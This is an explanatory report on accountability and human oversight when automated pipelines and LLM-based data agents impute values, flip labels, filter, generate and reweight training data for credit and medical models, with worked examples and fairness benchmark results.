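# Human Oversight and Accountability for Autonomous Systems That Change Training Data in High-Stakes Domains

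## Training data, automatic changes and accountability

Training data are the examples from which a computer program fits a machine-learning model. In lending, an example is usually a past loan, described by facts about the borrower, such as income and existing debts, and a label that records whether the loan was "repaid" or "defaulted". In medicine, it might be a scan with the label "tumour present". During training, the program adjusts the model's internal values to make the total error, the gap between the model's outputs and the labels, as small as possible. An organisation then applies the model to people whose outcomes are still unknown.

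Real data contain gaps and errors, such as a missing income, an extra zero or a recorded default that was actually the bank's mistake. Analysts traditionally dealt with such records by hand or with scripts they wrote for the purpose. Software can now choose which records to alter and alter them without a person approving each change, which is called an autonomous pipeline. Most discussion of human oversight concerns a later stage, when a person checks the score a model has given somebody, but by then the model has already been trained on the altered data.

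### A lender's monthly retraining

A hypothetical lender retrains its credit model every month on 400,000 past loans. Before training starts, a software agent alters 20,000 of the loan records (5 per cent) without any person seeing the individual changes. In 12,000 records, it fills in a missing income with an estimate (imputation). In 6,000, it replaces an outlier, a value far outside the usual range. In the other 2,000, it flips the repayment label, from "repaid" to "defaulted" or the reverse, because it classifies the existing label as an error.

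At one minute per record, checking 20,000 changes a month would take about 333 hours, or nearly all the working time of two full-time employees.

### How a changed record affects a new applicant

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. Code a repaid loan as +1 and a default as −1, and let the lender approve anyone who scores above zero. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, rearranged the standard least-squares formula so that the training labels stand apart from everything else. A new applicant's score is then

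score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the labels of the n past loans. The z's depend on the applicant's own facts and on the facts about all the past borrowers. (In matrix form z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, with x for the applicant and X for the table of past borrowers.) In other words, the score is a weighted sum of other people's repayment records.

Flipping one loan's label from +1 to −1 moves the score by twice that loan's z, which is tiny when there are 400,000 loans, but many flips together can change a decision. Suppose an applicant scores +0.08 and 2,000 flipped labels each lower the score by 0.00005. Together they lower it by 0.10, to −0.02, and the lender turns the applicant down. Filling in a missing income instead changes the table X and potentially all of the z's, so past loans may count for slightly more or less than before.

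For each test applicant, Meyer and colleagues ranked the training labels by how strongly each could push the prediction towards the opposite answer, changed the most influential ones and checked whether the prediction flipped. On US mortgage data, changing 0.5 per cent of the labels could reverse the prediction for 20.6 per cent of applicants, and changing 1 per cent could reverse it for 38.7 per cent.

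The hypothetical lender's 2,000 flips also come to 0.5 per cent, but the 20.6 per cent figure does not predict their effect. The researchers chose the worst possible set of labels separately for each applicant, and a single batch of flips need not be the worst for every applicant at once. If an agent flips labels in both directions with no particular pattern, most of the effects cancel out. Its errors become a problem when they lean one way, for example against borrowers with irregular pay.

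Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set of labels that would overturn one given prediction. They used logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring. Their algorithm estimates how much each relabelling would shift the prediction, then adds relabellings, largest effect first, until the estimate crosses the approval threshold. On loan-default data it found a candidate set for 61 per cent of test cases, and retraining on the altered labels really did reverse the prediction in 49 per cent. Across their datasets the sets were often under 2 per cent of the training data. The abstract puts it more strongly, that relabelling so few points "can always flip a prediction", and their own loan results don't support that. (A failed search doesn't prove that no such set exists, either, because the algorithm relies on an approximation.)

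In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) studied predictive multiplicity, which arises when several models perform about equally well overall but give the same person different answers. Which answer the person gets then depends on which model the developer happened to pick. In an income-prediction task with missing values, between 14 and 24 per cent of people were open to such conflicts, depending on how the researchers filled them in. The researchers designed their own imputation methods to push the figure down or up, so an ordinary choice between standard methods may well matter less. Their general framework compares "neighbouring" datasets, which are equal in size and identical except for a small number of records. The lender's data before and after the agent's run are such a pair.

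Automatic changes can also improve a model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, describes an algorithm that labelled many more post-release outcomes than were available before. The extra labels improved the predictions and reduced disparities in error rates. The alternative was outdated data or proxy labels, which stand in for the outcome of interest. Similarly, if the lender switched the agent off, it would be training on records with missing incomes and any wrong labels they contain.

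### The decision and the data change

Suppose the model scores an applicant below zero and the lender passes the case to a loan officer. The officer can compare the stated income with a payslip, ask about an old debt and overrule the score. But nothing in the file shows that the score would have been higher if the agent had not changed certain other people's labels. Overruling the score helps this applicant but does not change the model, which will also score the next one.

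Reviewing the data change is a separate task, which can happen before any of these applicants has applied. The reviewer compares the old values with the new ones, and examines the rule that produced the changes and how the retrained model behaves differently. If the change was bad, the remedy is to restore the earlier data and retrain the model, which can alter every later applicant's score. A lender could do one of these reviews carefully and skip the other.

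Monitoring a model's overall accuracy is not enough, because individual predictions can become more fragile while accuracy holds steady. When Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a growing share of their training data, up to 30 per cent, accuracy on test cases did not noticeably decline, but the number of training labels that would have to change to overturn a typical prediction fell clearly.

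A decision can sometimes be traced back to the training data. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in a hate-speech dataset and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier marked the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate. Their algorithm traced the error to one mislabelled training example, and correcting that label before training would have prevented the error. They propose such tracing as a way for people to challenge a model's output. In the lender's case, it would work only if somebody contested the refusal and the original labels still existed.

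Meyer and colleagues suggest that when changing a small number of labels could reverse someone's result, and the stakes are high, the case could go to a human or to another model. A loan officer, for example, would then spend time on the cases where the data are least conclusive, though the data themselves would stay the same.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, distinguishes between liability, responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Liability concerns the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. In the lender's case, it would chiefly mean a legal duty to compensate applicants for harm. Responsibility can refer simply to the causal link between an actor and an outcome, and may or may not carry moral blame. Accountability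 is the expectation that organisations and individuals can explain the reasons for their decisions and, when the outcome is bad, act to get a better one next time.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a narrower definition of accountability that is easier to test against a real arrangement. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or the actor's superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, including informal ones such as public disgrace, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Some scholars disagree and think reporting and debate are enough.

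In the lender's case, the actor is the company or a named manager in it, the forum might be a financial supervisor, and the conduct is letting an agent alter 20,000 records unseen. If the lender kept no copy of the old values, it cannot properly explain what it did, and the process fails at the first step. Traceability under the OECD principle accordingly covers datasets as well as processes and decisions. However, a log of changes would not be enough by itself. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, and a lender that posted its full log online would still be accountable to nobody unless a particular body could question it and act on the answers.

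In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi connect accountability to delegation. When one party hands a task to another, the duty to give an account limits what the second party can do with the power it received. They also point out that a party can be accountable without being morally responsible, for example under strict liability, where the law requires no proof of fault. A person can also be morally responsible without owing an account to anyone in particular.

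Causal responsibility, accountability and liability for one bad data change can therefore fall on different parties. For example, an engineer at a software vendor who wrote the rule that flips the labels is causally responsible. The lender's head of credit risk is accountable because they have to explain the results to the supervisor, and the lender is liable if a court orders it to compensate applicants. The agent caused the flips in the most literal sense, but it cannot be an actor of the kind that Bovens describes because software cannot be punished by a fine or a dismissal.

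### How much the software does alone

Vendors and researchers use the term "data agent" for everything from a chatbot that suggests a database query to a supposed automatic data scientist. To clarify the term, *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale from L0 to L5, modelled on the engineering standard for grading self-driving cars. It defines data agents as systems built around large language models that carry out data work, and grades each one by who designs the sequence of steps, who executes it and who supervises.

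| Level | What the agent does | What the human does | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Nothing | All the data work | Manual work and hand-written scripts |
| L1, assistance | Answers requests, for example by suggesting a missing value or writing cleaning code | Designs the steps, runs them and checks the agent's output | Many |
| L2, partial autonomy | Works directly on the data, uses tools and adjusts to the results, within a set procedure | Designs and manages the overall pipeline | Many |
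| L3, conditional autonomy | Designs and runs the whole pipeline from a general goal | Supervises | Partial examples only ("Proto-L3") |
| L4, high autonomy | Finds problems unasked and fixes them | Looks on and receives the results | None |
| L5, full autonomy | Invents new methods | Nothing | None |

Zhu and colleagues find no complete L3 system. Their Proto-L3 group includes commercial products from Google and Snowflake as well as research prototypes, and these mostly still depend on tools and operations that people defined in advance. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference tutorial based on the survey, calls fully realised L4 and L5 agents speculative. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, sets out a similar L1 to L5 scale for acquiring training data and generating synthetic examples.

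The scale does not measure how closely people check the data. The hypothetical lender's agent needs only L2. If staff set the monthly routine (fill the gaps, replace the outliers, repair the labels, retrain) and the agent only chooses the values, then people designed the pipeline but nobody looked at the 20,000 changes. One L2 design in the survey goes further, with the agent cleaning a dataset, submitting it for a test training run and using the resulting model's score to guide the next round of cleaning. That score may favor edits that help on average, regardless of how they affect a small group of borrowers.

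The scale also does not settle who is accountable. Zhu and colleagues define L4 as the level at which humans "delegate full responsibility" to the agent. Humans can delegate the work, but under Bovens's definition of accountability they cannot delegate the duty to answer for it to an agent that faces no consequences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, for present systems, accountability stays with people and the design process. Luo and colleagues add that assigning responsibility becomes more important and more difficult as autonomy grows, especially once agents can modify data on their own.

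The lender's case leaves three questions open. Who is accountable for the 20,000 changes: the lender, the vendor, or an individual at either? What review is appropriate when reading every record is impractical and a flipped repayment label may matter far more than an estimated income? What do the rules require for the data changes, as opposed to the loan decisions?

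## How autonomous pipelines change training data

The hypothetical lender's agent filled in incomes, replaced outliers and flipped labels. Other pipelines also delete records, create new ones, extract labels from documents and change how much each record counts in training. These operations fail in different ways, and some leave much less evidence in the finished dataset than others.

### Missing values and outliers

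The simplest imputation program fills every blank in a column with the column's average. If three borrowers earn $20,000, $30,000 and $70,000 and a fourth income is missing, the fourth borrower gets $40,000. A more refined version averages only the values of similar people. If the fourth borrower works part-time, like the first two, the estimate falls to $25,000.

Newer programs use a language model to fill in missing values. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of data preparation and describes two main approaches. The program either prompts the model for the missing value directly or first searches other tables and documents for relevant facts and adds them to the prompt.

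All of these methods estimate missing values from other entries, so they go wrong when people who left blanks differ from people who didn't. Borrowers with irregular pay may leave the income box empty because they have no single figure to give, and the average income of salaried borrowers may be far too high an estimate for them. A language model can also make up a plausible figure. Zhou and colleagues list such hallucinations as a persistent problem even in advanced agents. Once the estimate is in the table, it looks the same as a reported income unless the pipeline adds a column to mark it.

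Outlier replacement needs a rule for what counts as too far from the rest, such as three standard deviations from the column's average. The program blanks the outlier or replaces it with the average or the nearest permitted value. An income of $3,000,000 on an application for a $5,000 loan is probably $30,000 with two extra zeros. But a farmer who sold some land last year may have earned ten times the usual amount, and the rule treats both cases alike because it measures only how far a value is from the rest. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a payslip or a tax return.

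### Filtering and deduplication

Filters remove records from a dataset. *LLM-AutoDP* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses several to prepare medical questions and answers for training chatbots. One removes near-duplicates with MinHash, which computes a compact fingerprint of each text so that similar texts tend to have matching fingerprints. Others remove texts that are too long, short, repetitive or full of special characters.

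Two patients may ask the same short question about a cough and get the same standard answer. If the program deletes one of their records as a duplicate, a common complaint looks rarer than it is. A minimum length requirement removes records from patients who write briefly. The new dataset contains no trace of the deleted records, whereas an edited record is still there to inspect.

In tables, the equivalent task is to find records that refer to the same person, and a false match gives one borrower another person's debts. Zhou and colleagues note that models trained for this task perform significantly worse on kinds of records they did not train on.

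Some pipelines also screen for "quality". Huang and colleagues had a language model label 200,000 texts as either good enough or in need of more processing, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. The smaller model's output determines which records the pipeline leaves unchanged, so the first model's standard of quality affects the whole dataset.

### Label repair

Label repair programs look for labels that disagree with the rest of the data. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a widely applicable method and released it as an open-source package, cleanlab. It needs the existing labels and, for each example, a model's predicted probability of every possible label. The model must not have trained on the example it is predicting. (One can split the loans into five parts, for instance, and predict each part with a model fitted to the other four.)

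The program first computes a threshold for each label j:

t(j) = the average predicted probability of j, over all examples currently labelled j

Suppose the loans labelled "repaid" have an average predicted repayment probability of 0.90, and the loans labelled "defaulted" have an average predicted default probability of 0.60. The program uses these averages as thresholds. It flags a loan labelled "repaid" if its predicted default probability is at least 0.60, and a loan labelled "defaulted" if its predicted repayment probability is at least 0.90. With more than two labels, several may reach their thresholds, and the program then chooses the most probable of them.

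The program flags a loan labelled "repaid" with a default probability of 0.70, because 0.70 is above the 0.60 threshold for default. It doesn't flag a loan labelled "defaulted" with a repayment probability of 0.85, because 0.85 is below the 0.90 threshold for repayment. A simpler program that always chose the more probable label would have changed both. The thresholds are separate because a model may be more confident overall about one label than the other.

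The program then counts the examples for each pair of given label and probable true label to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues drop the flagged examples and give the remaining ones extra weight to compensate. The lender's agent flips their labels instead, which is riskier because flipping a correct label adds a false example to the data as well as losing a good one.

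On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method estimated that 645 missile pictures had the broader label "projectile". Cleaning the data moderately improved the accuracy of models trained on it. The method also beat seven other methods on CIFAR, another image dataset.

The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. That is reasonable for photographs, where people confuse animals that look alike, such as leopards and jaguars. For loans, it would mean that every repaid loan was equally likely to be mislabeled "defaulted", regardless of the borrower or the branch that kept the file. If one branch recorded late payments as defaults, the model may learn that mistake as a real pattern, and the program would then be unlikely to flag it. The correct label for a freelancer who repaid despite an unpromising file, on the other hand, looks like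 an error. If the agent flips that label, next month's model has one fewer example of a freelancer who repaid and becomes a little more likely to flag the next one.

Some programs change labels that nobody believes are clerical errors. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe "massaging", which flips selected labels until two groups have the same share of favourable ones. A woman an employer turned down might then appear in the training data as hired. Labels are flipped to stop the model from learning the employer's past discrimination, regardless of whether they were accurate. A change log that records only "label flipped" would not distinguish this from a corrected typing error.

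### Labels from free text

Many archives contain notes but no label column. A pipeline can give each note to a language model, along with a list of permitted labels and their definitions, and store the answer as the label. This approach is attractive because it costs less. Zhou and colleagues point out that expert labelling is too expensive at scale and that the quality of crowdsourced labels is unstable.

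Take a scan report that reads "No evidence of tumour. Mother treated for breast cancer." The right label is "no tumour", but a model can miss the negation or attribute the mother's illness to the patient. Other reports have no obvious right answer. Whether "small shadow, probably benign, repeat in six months" counts as a tumour depends on the definition in the prompt, and rewording one sentence of that definition could change the labels of thousands of patients. These mistakes are harder to catch than bad label repairs, because there is no earlier label to compare with and the reviewer has to go back to the note. (Lenders sometimes go further and infer repayment labels for applicants they rejected, who have no repayment history.)

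### Synthetic examples

A program that writes synthetic examples takes a few real ones and produces more in the same style. The LLM-AutoDP system can write a missing question, a missing answer or an entire question-and-answer pair. For tables, a common method called SMOTE picks two similar records and creates a third between them. Given two borrowers labelled "defaulted", with incomes of $20,000 and $30,000, it might create a third with the same label and an income of $25,000.

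Generated records inherit any errors in the records they came from. They may also contain details that no real person has, such as one and a half children. Generating records enlarges the dataset without adding evidence. If only 20 real borrowers in some group defaulted, a lender that generates another 80 learns nothing more about that group, but its model will fit those 20 people's circumstances much more closely.

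### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one contributes to the training error. Kamiran and Calders proposed it as an alternative to massaging, under the name "reweighing". For a person in group s with label y, the weight is

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

P(s) is the share of people in the data who belong to the group, P(y) is the share who have the label, and P(s, y) is the share who have both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

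Suppose that, of 100 past applicants, 50 are women and 60 have positive labels. Only 20 of the women have positive labels, so each of those 20 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive label | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, negative label | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, positive label | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, negative label | 10 | 2 | 20 |

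Before weighting, 40 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men have positive labels. Afterwards the figure is 60 per cent for both.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out what this does to a logistic regression that has the group as one of its inputs. In large samples, and if the model has the right form, the weights shift the log-odds of everyone in group s by

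logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | s), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the example, that multiplies every woman's odds of a positive outcome by 2.25 and every man's by 0.375. A woman's predicted probability of 45 per cent rises to about 65 per cent, and a man's of 60 per cent falls to 36 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, both decisions change. The developer may have wanted these changes if the original labels were discriminatory, but they introduce errors if the labels were accurate. In simulations of a medical risk model with accurate labels, Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting raised the share of missed cases in a higher-risk minority from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

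Reweighing is also useful only if the model can take weights into account, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on bias corrections, points out. It aims for equal shares of positive labels, not equal error rates. *FairBalance* (2021) shows that reweighing does not guarantee equal error rates when positive and negative labels are not equally common overall. The same paper analyses Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples until every combination of group and label is the same size. In the table above, it would add at least 60 synthetic applicants to bring each row up to 40. Fair-SMOTE guarantees balanced errors, but only on its own partly synthetic training data.

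*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, warns that reweighing makes the process less transparent because it subtly changes the composition of the data. A reviewer who compared the old and new records would find no differences and would have to ask for the weights to see the change.

### An agent that picks the steps

A pipeline with all these tools still has to choose which to use and in what order. The order matters because, if the pipeline fills in missing incomes with the average before it removes outliers, one income mistyped as $3,000,000 raises every filled-in value.

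In systems that automate the choice of data-processing steps, a language model proposes one or more sequences of steps, and the system adds the score from a test training run to the model's next prompt.

LLM-AutoDP, developed by Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, has four groups of tools: cleaning, rewriting existing text, generating new text and selecting the best examples. An agent can use one to four of these groups in any order, which gives 64 possible sequences, or it can do nothing. The agent is told in its prompt that it is working in "black-box mode" and cannot look at the data. This is meant to protect privacy, since someone who designs such a pipeline by hand would normally read patients' messages. The agent plans without seeing the messages, but the language models that rewrite and screen them do process their contents.

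The agent proposes up to four sequences in the first round. The system applies each one to a fifth of the data, trains a small language model on the result, and calculates the gain in score over a model trained on the raw data. It allows at most five rounds. On cMedQA2, a set of Chinese medical questions and answers, cleaning alone improved the score by 0.03, cleaning plus generation by 0.10, and cleaning plus rewriting by 0.68. In the second round, the agent put generation between cleaning and rewriting, reasoning that rewriting could repair flaws in the generated text, and the gain rose to 0.75. The agent had still seen none of the messages, so it could not know what flaws, if any, the generated text had.

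Huang and colleagues then trained three larger models on the processed data. Two other language models, GPT-4 and Baichuan-M1, compared these models' answers with those of models trained on raw data. With GPT-4 as judge, the models trained on processed data won 84 to 89 per cent of comparisons on two of the datasets. On a third, Huatuo-26M-Lite, they won 54 to 66 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. The agent classified a fourth dataset as needing no processing.

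Raw data is a weak baseline, though, and the agent did much less well against a pipeline that ran all four groups of tools in a fixed order. On Chinese medical dialogues, Baichuan-M1 rated the agent's version better in about 40 per cent of cases and the fixed pipeline's better in 34 to 39 per cent, with the rest ties. The agent narrowly lost one comparison on Huatuo-26M-Lite. Most of the benefit seems to come from processing the data at all, rather than from the agent's choices.

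The judges' instructions rank accuracy first, then safety, fluency and conciseness, and the higher criterion decides any conflict, so an answer that is slightly more accurate but less safe should win. The definition of fluency includes a "friendly and enthusiastic tone", which a rewriting tool can add without improving the medical content. None of the criteria covers whether the answers are equally good for different groups of patients.

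### Rewriting a clinical pipeline

*DoctorAgents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the language models more freedom. The system writes and revises the code that turns hospital records into training examples, so one edit can alter every example. Unlike LLM-AutoDP's planner, its agents receive sample records and statistics about each variable.

One agent turns the task into a specification and another writes the first version of the code. If the code crashes, a third repairs it. An evaluator then criticises the working pipeline in plain language, an optimiser converts the criticism into local edits, and a logger records which edits helped. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. A specialised version uses separate agents to prepare the data and to build the model, and runs for up to 15 cycles.

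The team tested both versions on three tasks from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and on a group of patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The specialised version had the best average in all four, but not by much:

| Task | DoctorAgents, specialised | Best outside competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.520 ± 0.076 | 0.509 ± 0.034 |
| Readmission within seven days | 0.212 ± 0.047 | 0.192 ± 0.044 |
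| Stay longer than three days | 0.704 ± 0.019 | 0.692 ± 0.024 |
| Response to arthritis drug | 0.577 ± 0.088 | 0.564 ± 0.121 |

The first three rows measure how well the model picks out the positive cases without false alarms. In the last row, guessing would score 0.5. The ± figures are standard deviations over five splits of the data, and they are larger than the differences between the columns.

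The score used to guide such a search also tends to overstate how well the result performs. In a test on the readmission task, the general version scored about 0.255 on the validation patients used to guide its revisions (0.215 without the logger's memory), but averaged 0.190 on patients held back until the end.

Some of the variables the agents invented reflect what hospital staff do as much as the patient's condition. They include the number of glucose tests in the first 48 hours, the number of heart-rate readings in the last six hours and the time since the last lactate test. These variables can improve predictions because staff watch sicker patients more closely. But the model may also rate a patient who got little attention as healthier, and a new monitoring routine could change the predictions without any change in the patients. Wang and colleagues checked whether the variables made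 sense, but they used another language model, GPT-5.4, as the reviewer. It rated 7 to 8 per cent more of them as well justified or clinically reasonable than of those from two rival systems.

### Choosing a fairness measure

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates bias correction for people without technical training. The user uploads a table, and the system looks for patterns of missing values in different demographic groups, then suggests which attributes are sensitive and which outcome to predict. It fills in missing values, sometimes with averages for each demographic group, and trains an ordinary model as a baseline. It then applies a correction, such as reweighing the data or changing the training procedure, and adjusts the settings until the remaining gap between groups is close to a limit the user chose. Users can override the suggestions at each point.

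The tests used census records to predict who earned over $50,000 and law students' records to predict who passed the bar exam. The limit on the gap was 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01. FairAgent kept the gap within tolerance with each of five language models. Accuracy was mostly about 82 to 85 per cent on the census data and 90 per cent on the law data. But it fell to 72.5 per cent in one law-school run with Gemini 2.0, so the choice of language model can matter a good deal. The reported results all come from two methods that act during training. Dai and colleagues give none for reweighing, so their figures provide little evidence of how well the system changes training data.

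The gap can be measured in two ways. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model approves, while equalized odds compares the model's error rates for each group. A model that perfectly reproduced the labels of the 100 applicants above would approve 40 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men. Under equalized odds the gap would be zero and FairAgent would have nothing to correct, but under demographic parity the gap would be 0.40, eight times the limit. Which measure is right depends on whether the old labels reflect merit or discrimination, which can't be determined from the labels alone. A user who accepts the suggested measure is making a judgement about this, perhaps without noticing.

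Programs that only measure bias make similar choices. *BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to rate the severity of bias in a table. Its ratings agreed with the reference answer in up to 78 per cent of tasks. The reference answer was the highest of five standard metrics, a choice that treats missing a bias as worse than raising a false alarm. The agent also deals with missing values and outliers before it measures bias, so its rating describes the cleaned table, and the cleaning may have hidden or created some of the bias.

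### What counts as an error

*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design. A person first corrects a small sample of rows, which takes one to two hours. Language models use the sample to write a cleaning program. Ordinary code then tests the program on the sample and sends its mistakes back for revision. Every repair has a guard, a condition that a value must meet before the program may change it. For instance, the program fills a blank only if another column or related records determine the value. The finished program runs without a language model, and people can read it, store it and reuse it on the next batch.

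TabClean had the best balance of precision and recall on five of six test tables. It did worse than two older systems on the hospital data, where the sample was too small for it to tell rare but valid addresses and identifiers from wrong ones. On a tax table of 200,000 rows, it made 118,150 correct repairs and changed no cell that was already right, for eight cents in language-model fees.

Precision was 0.99 or 1.00 throughout, but even a precision of 1.00 does not mean that every change was right. A change counts as a false positive only when the program alters a cell that was already correct. If the program replaces one wrong value with another, the cell counts as a missed error, which lowers recall, not precision.

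A repair that the benchmark counts as correct can still be wrong. The benchmark treats a reference table as clean and defines an error as any cell that differs from it. In the tax data, the program removed the leading zeros from ZIP codes such as 00627, and the benchmark counted these changes as successful repairs because the ZIP codes in the reference table have no leading zeros. But ZIP codes in New England, New Jersey and Puerto Rico begin with zero, and neither 0627 nor 627 is a valid US ZIP code.

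## What automatic changes do to a model's decisions

A table with fewer wrong cells doesn't necessarily produce a better model. To find out how a cleaning program affects decisions, researchers train one model on the original records and another on the cleaned ones, then compare the models' decisions about people who weren't in the training data. They have to compare the results separately for different groups, because a change that helps most people can still hurt some.

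### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for loans that they would repay. The lender can't identify these good payers in advance, and its model refuses some of them. The lender then cleans its training data and retrains the model:

| Good payers approved | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
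| Group B | 150 of 200 (75%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |
| Both groups | 950 of 1,200 (79%) | 996 of 1,200 (83%) |
| Gap between A and B | 5 points | 12 points |

The new model approves 46 more good payers than the old one, but it approves good payers in group B slightly less often, and the gap between the groups has more than doubled. A lender that looks only at the total will count the cleaning as a success.

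A model satisfies equal opportunity if it approves the same share of good payers in each group. The last row of the table is the equal opportunity gap:

equal opportunity gap = (good payers approved ÷ all good payers) in A − the same share in B

Predictive parity concerns the people who got loans. A model satisfies it if the same share of approved applicants repay in each group:

predictive parity gap = (good payers approved ÷ everyone approved) in A − the same share in B

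The two gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose that after the cleaning, the lender still approves 1,000 people in group A, but its approvals in group B fall from 200 to 172. The share of approved applicants who repay rises from 80 to 85 per cent in group A and from 75 to 85 per cent in group B. This closes the predictive parity gap, and the lender makes fewer bad loans, but four more good payers in group B go without a loan.

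### Cleaned data against uncleaned data

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, ran this comparison on five public datasets: two of census records, two about credit and one about heart disease. They compared groups by sex, race or age. They made standard repairs, filling in missing values and replacing outliers with averages or common values, and flipping the labels that cleanlab flagged as errors.

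The study used three types of model: logistic regression, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar past cases) and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees). For each combination of dataset, model type and repair, it trained 100 models on different samples and settings, for a total of 26,400 models. A statistical test then classified each repair's effect as better, worse or insignificant.

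The table shows the share of configurations in which a repair had a significant effect. A configuration is one combination of dataset, group, model type and repair method. The counts come from the accepted manuscript by Guha and colleagues.

| Repair | Configurations | Equal opportunity, worse / better | Predictive parity, worse / better | Accuracy, worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 108 | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 30.6% | 13.0% / 43.5% |
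| Outliers | 189 | 48.7% / 3.7% | 23.8% / 14.8% | 47.6% / 22.2% |
| Labels | 21 | 4.8% / 81.0% | 47.6% / 33.3% | 23.8% / 61.9% |

Outlier repair did badly on every measure. The researchers attribute this to the many records that the detection rules wrongly flagged. The most harmful rule, which flags any value too far outside the middle half of the data, worsened fairness in about 42 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the rule based on three standard deviations.

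Filling in missing values tended to improve predictive parity and worsen equal opportunity, as in the worked example. Most models can't train on blanks, so the "uncleaned" version in this test left out incomplete records. Filling in blanks was therefore often worse for equal opportunity than deleting the records. Similarly, *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reports that deletion gave the highest average fairness, regardless of why the values were missing.

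Deleting incomplete records only partly solves the problem, because a lender can't delete a new applicant who leaves a box empty. Deletion may also remove more people from disadvantaged groups, who had more missing values in four of the six comparisons that Guha and colleagues made. For categories such as occupation, entering a constant like "unknown" worked better, improving fairness in 35 cases, against 18 for other methods. The constant lets the model learn from the fact that the value is missing, which filling in the most common occupation would hide.

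Label repair usually improved equal opportunity and accuracy, but it worsened predictive parity more often than it helped. It also worsened demographic parity (equal approval rates) more than 75 per cent of the time. These results are less certain than the others because they come from only 21 configurations (seven pairings of dataset and attribute, each with three model types).

Guha and colleagues also compared people with two disadvantages to people with neither, for example Black women with white men. In this comparison, repairing missing values improved fairness more often than it worsened it, reversing the earlier result. It improved equal opportunity in 27.8 per cent of configurations and worsened it in 22.2 per cent, and it improved predictive parity in 51.9 per cent and worsened it in 5.6 per cent. Repairing outliers still worsened equal opportunity far more often (33.3 per cent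 of configurations) than it improved it (0.9 per cent). Repairing labels improved equal opportunity in all 12 configurations but worsened predictive parity in eight. A lender that checks only men against women and white against Black applicants could therefore reject a repair that narrows the gap between white men and Black women.

Choosing the repair carefully could avoid much of the harm. The researchers grouped their results into 60 cases, each a combination of dataset, attribute, type of error and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one repair method did not worsen fairness, and in 30 at least one improved it. But only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. The researchers identified these methods after seeing the results, and the best method might change from one month's data to the next.

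### What the benchmark cannot settle

None of the five datasets has a verified clean version, so nobody knows which of the repairs were correct. To produce such a version, somebody would have to check the records against bank statements or medical files, but the publishers have usually removed the details that identify each person.

This also makes it hard to explain why, apart from missing values, the detection programs did not consistently flag more errors in disadvantaged groups. Errors may be spread evenly, or the programs may be good at finding the kinds of error that affect the majority and bad at finding the rest. Guha and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their data can't confirm it.

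The lack of verified labels affects the fairness scores too. The researchers never flipped labels in the test data, so a "good payer" is anyone the original file labels as one. If a bank wrongly recorded defaults for some borrowers in group B, a model that refuses similar people will look accurate, and a correct label repair may look harmful. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) makes the general point that accuracy and fairness scores based on biased data are likely to be biased as well.

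For missing values and outliers, the researchers repaired the test records as well as the training records. This is realistic, since a lender would probably apply the same program to new applications. But it means some of the change in decisions may come from the altered applications rather than the altered training data.

### Tests of language-model cleaners

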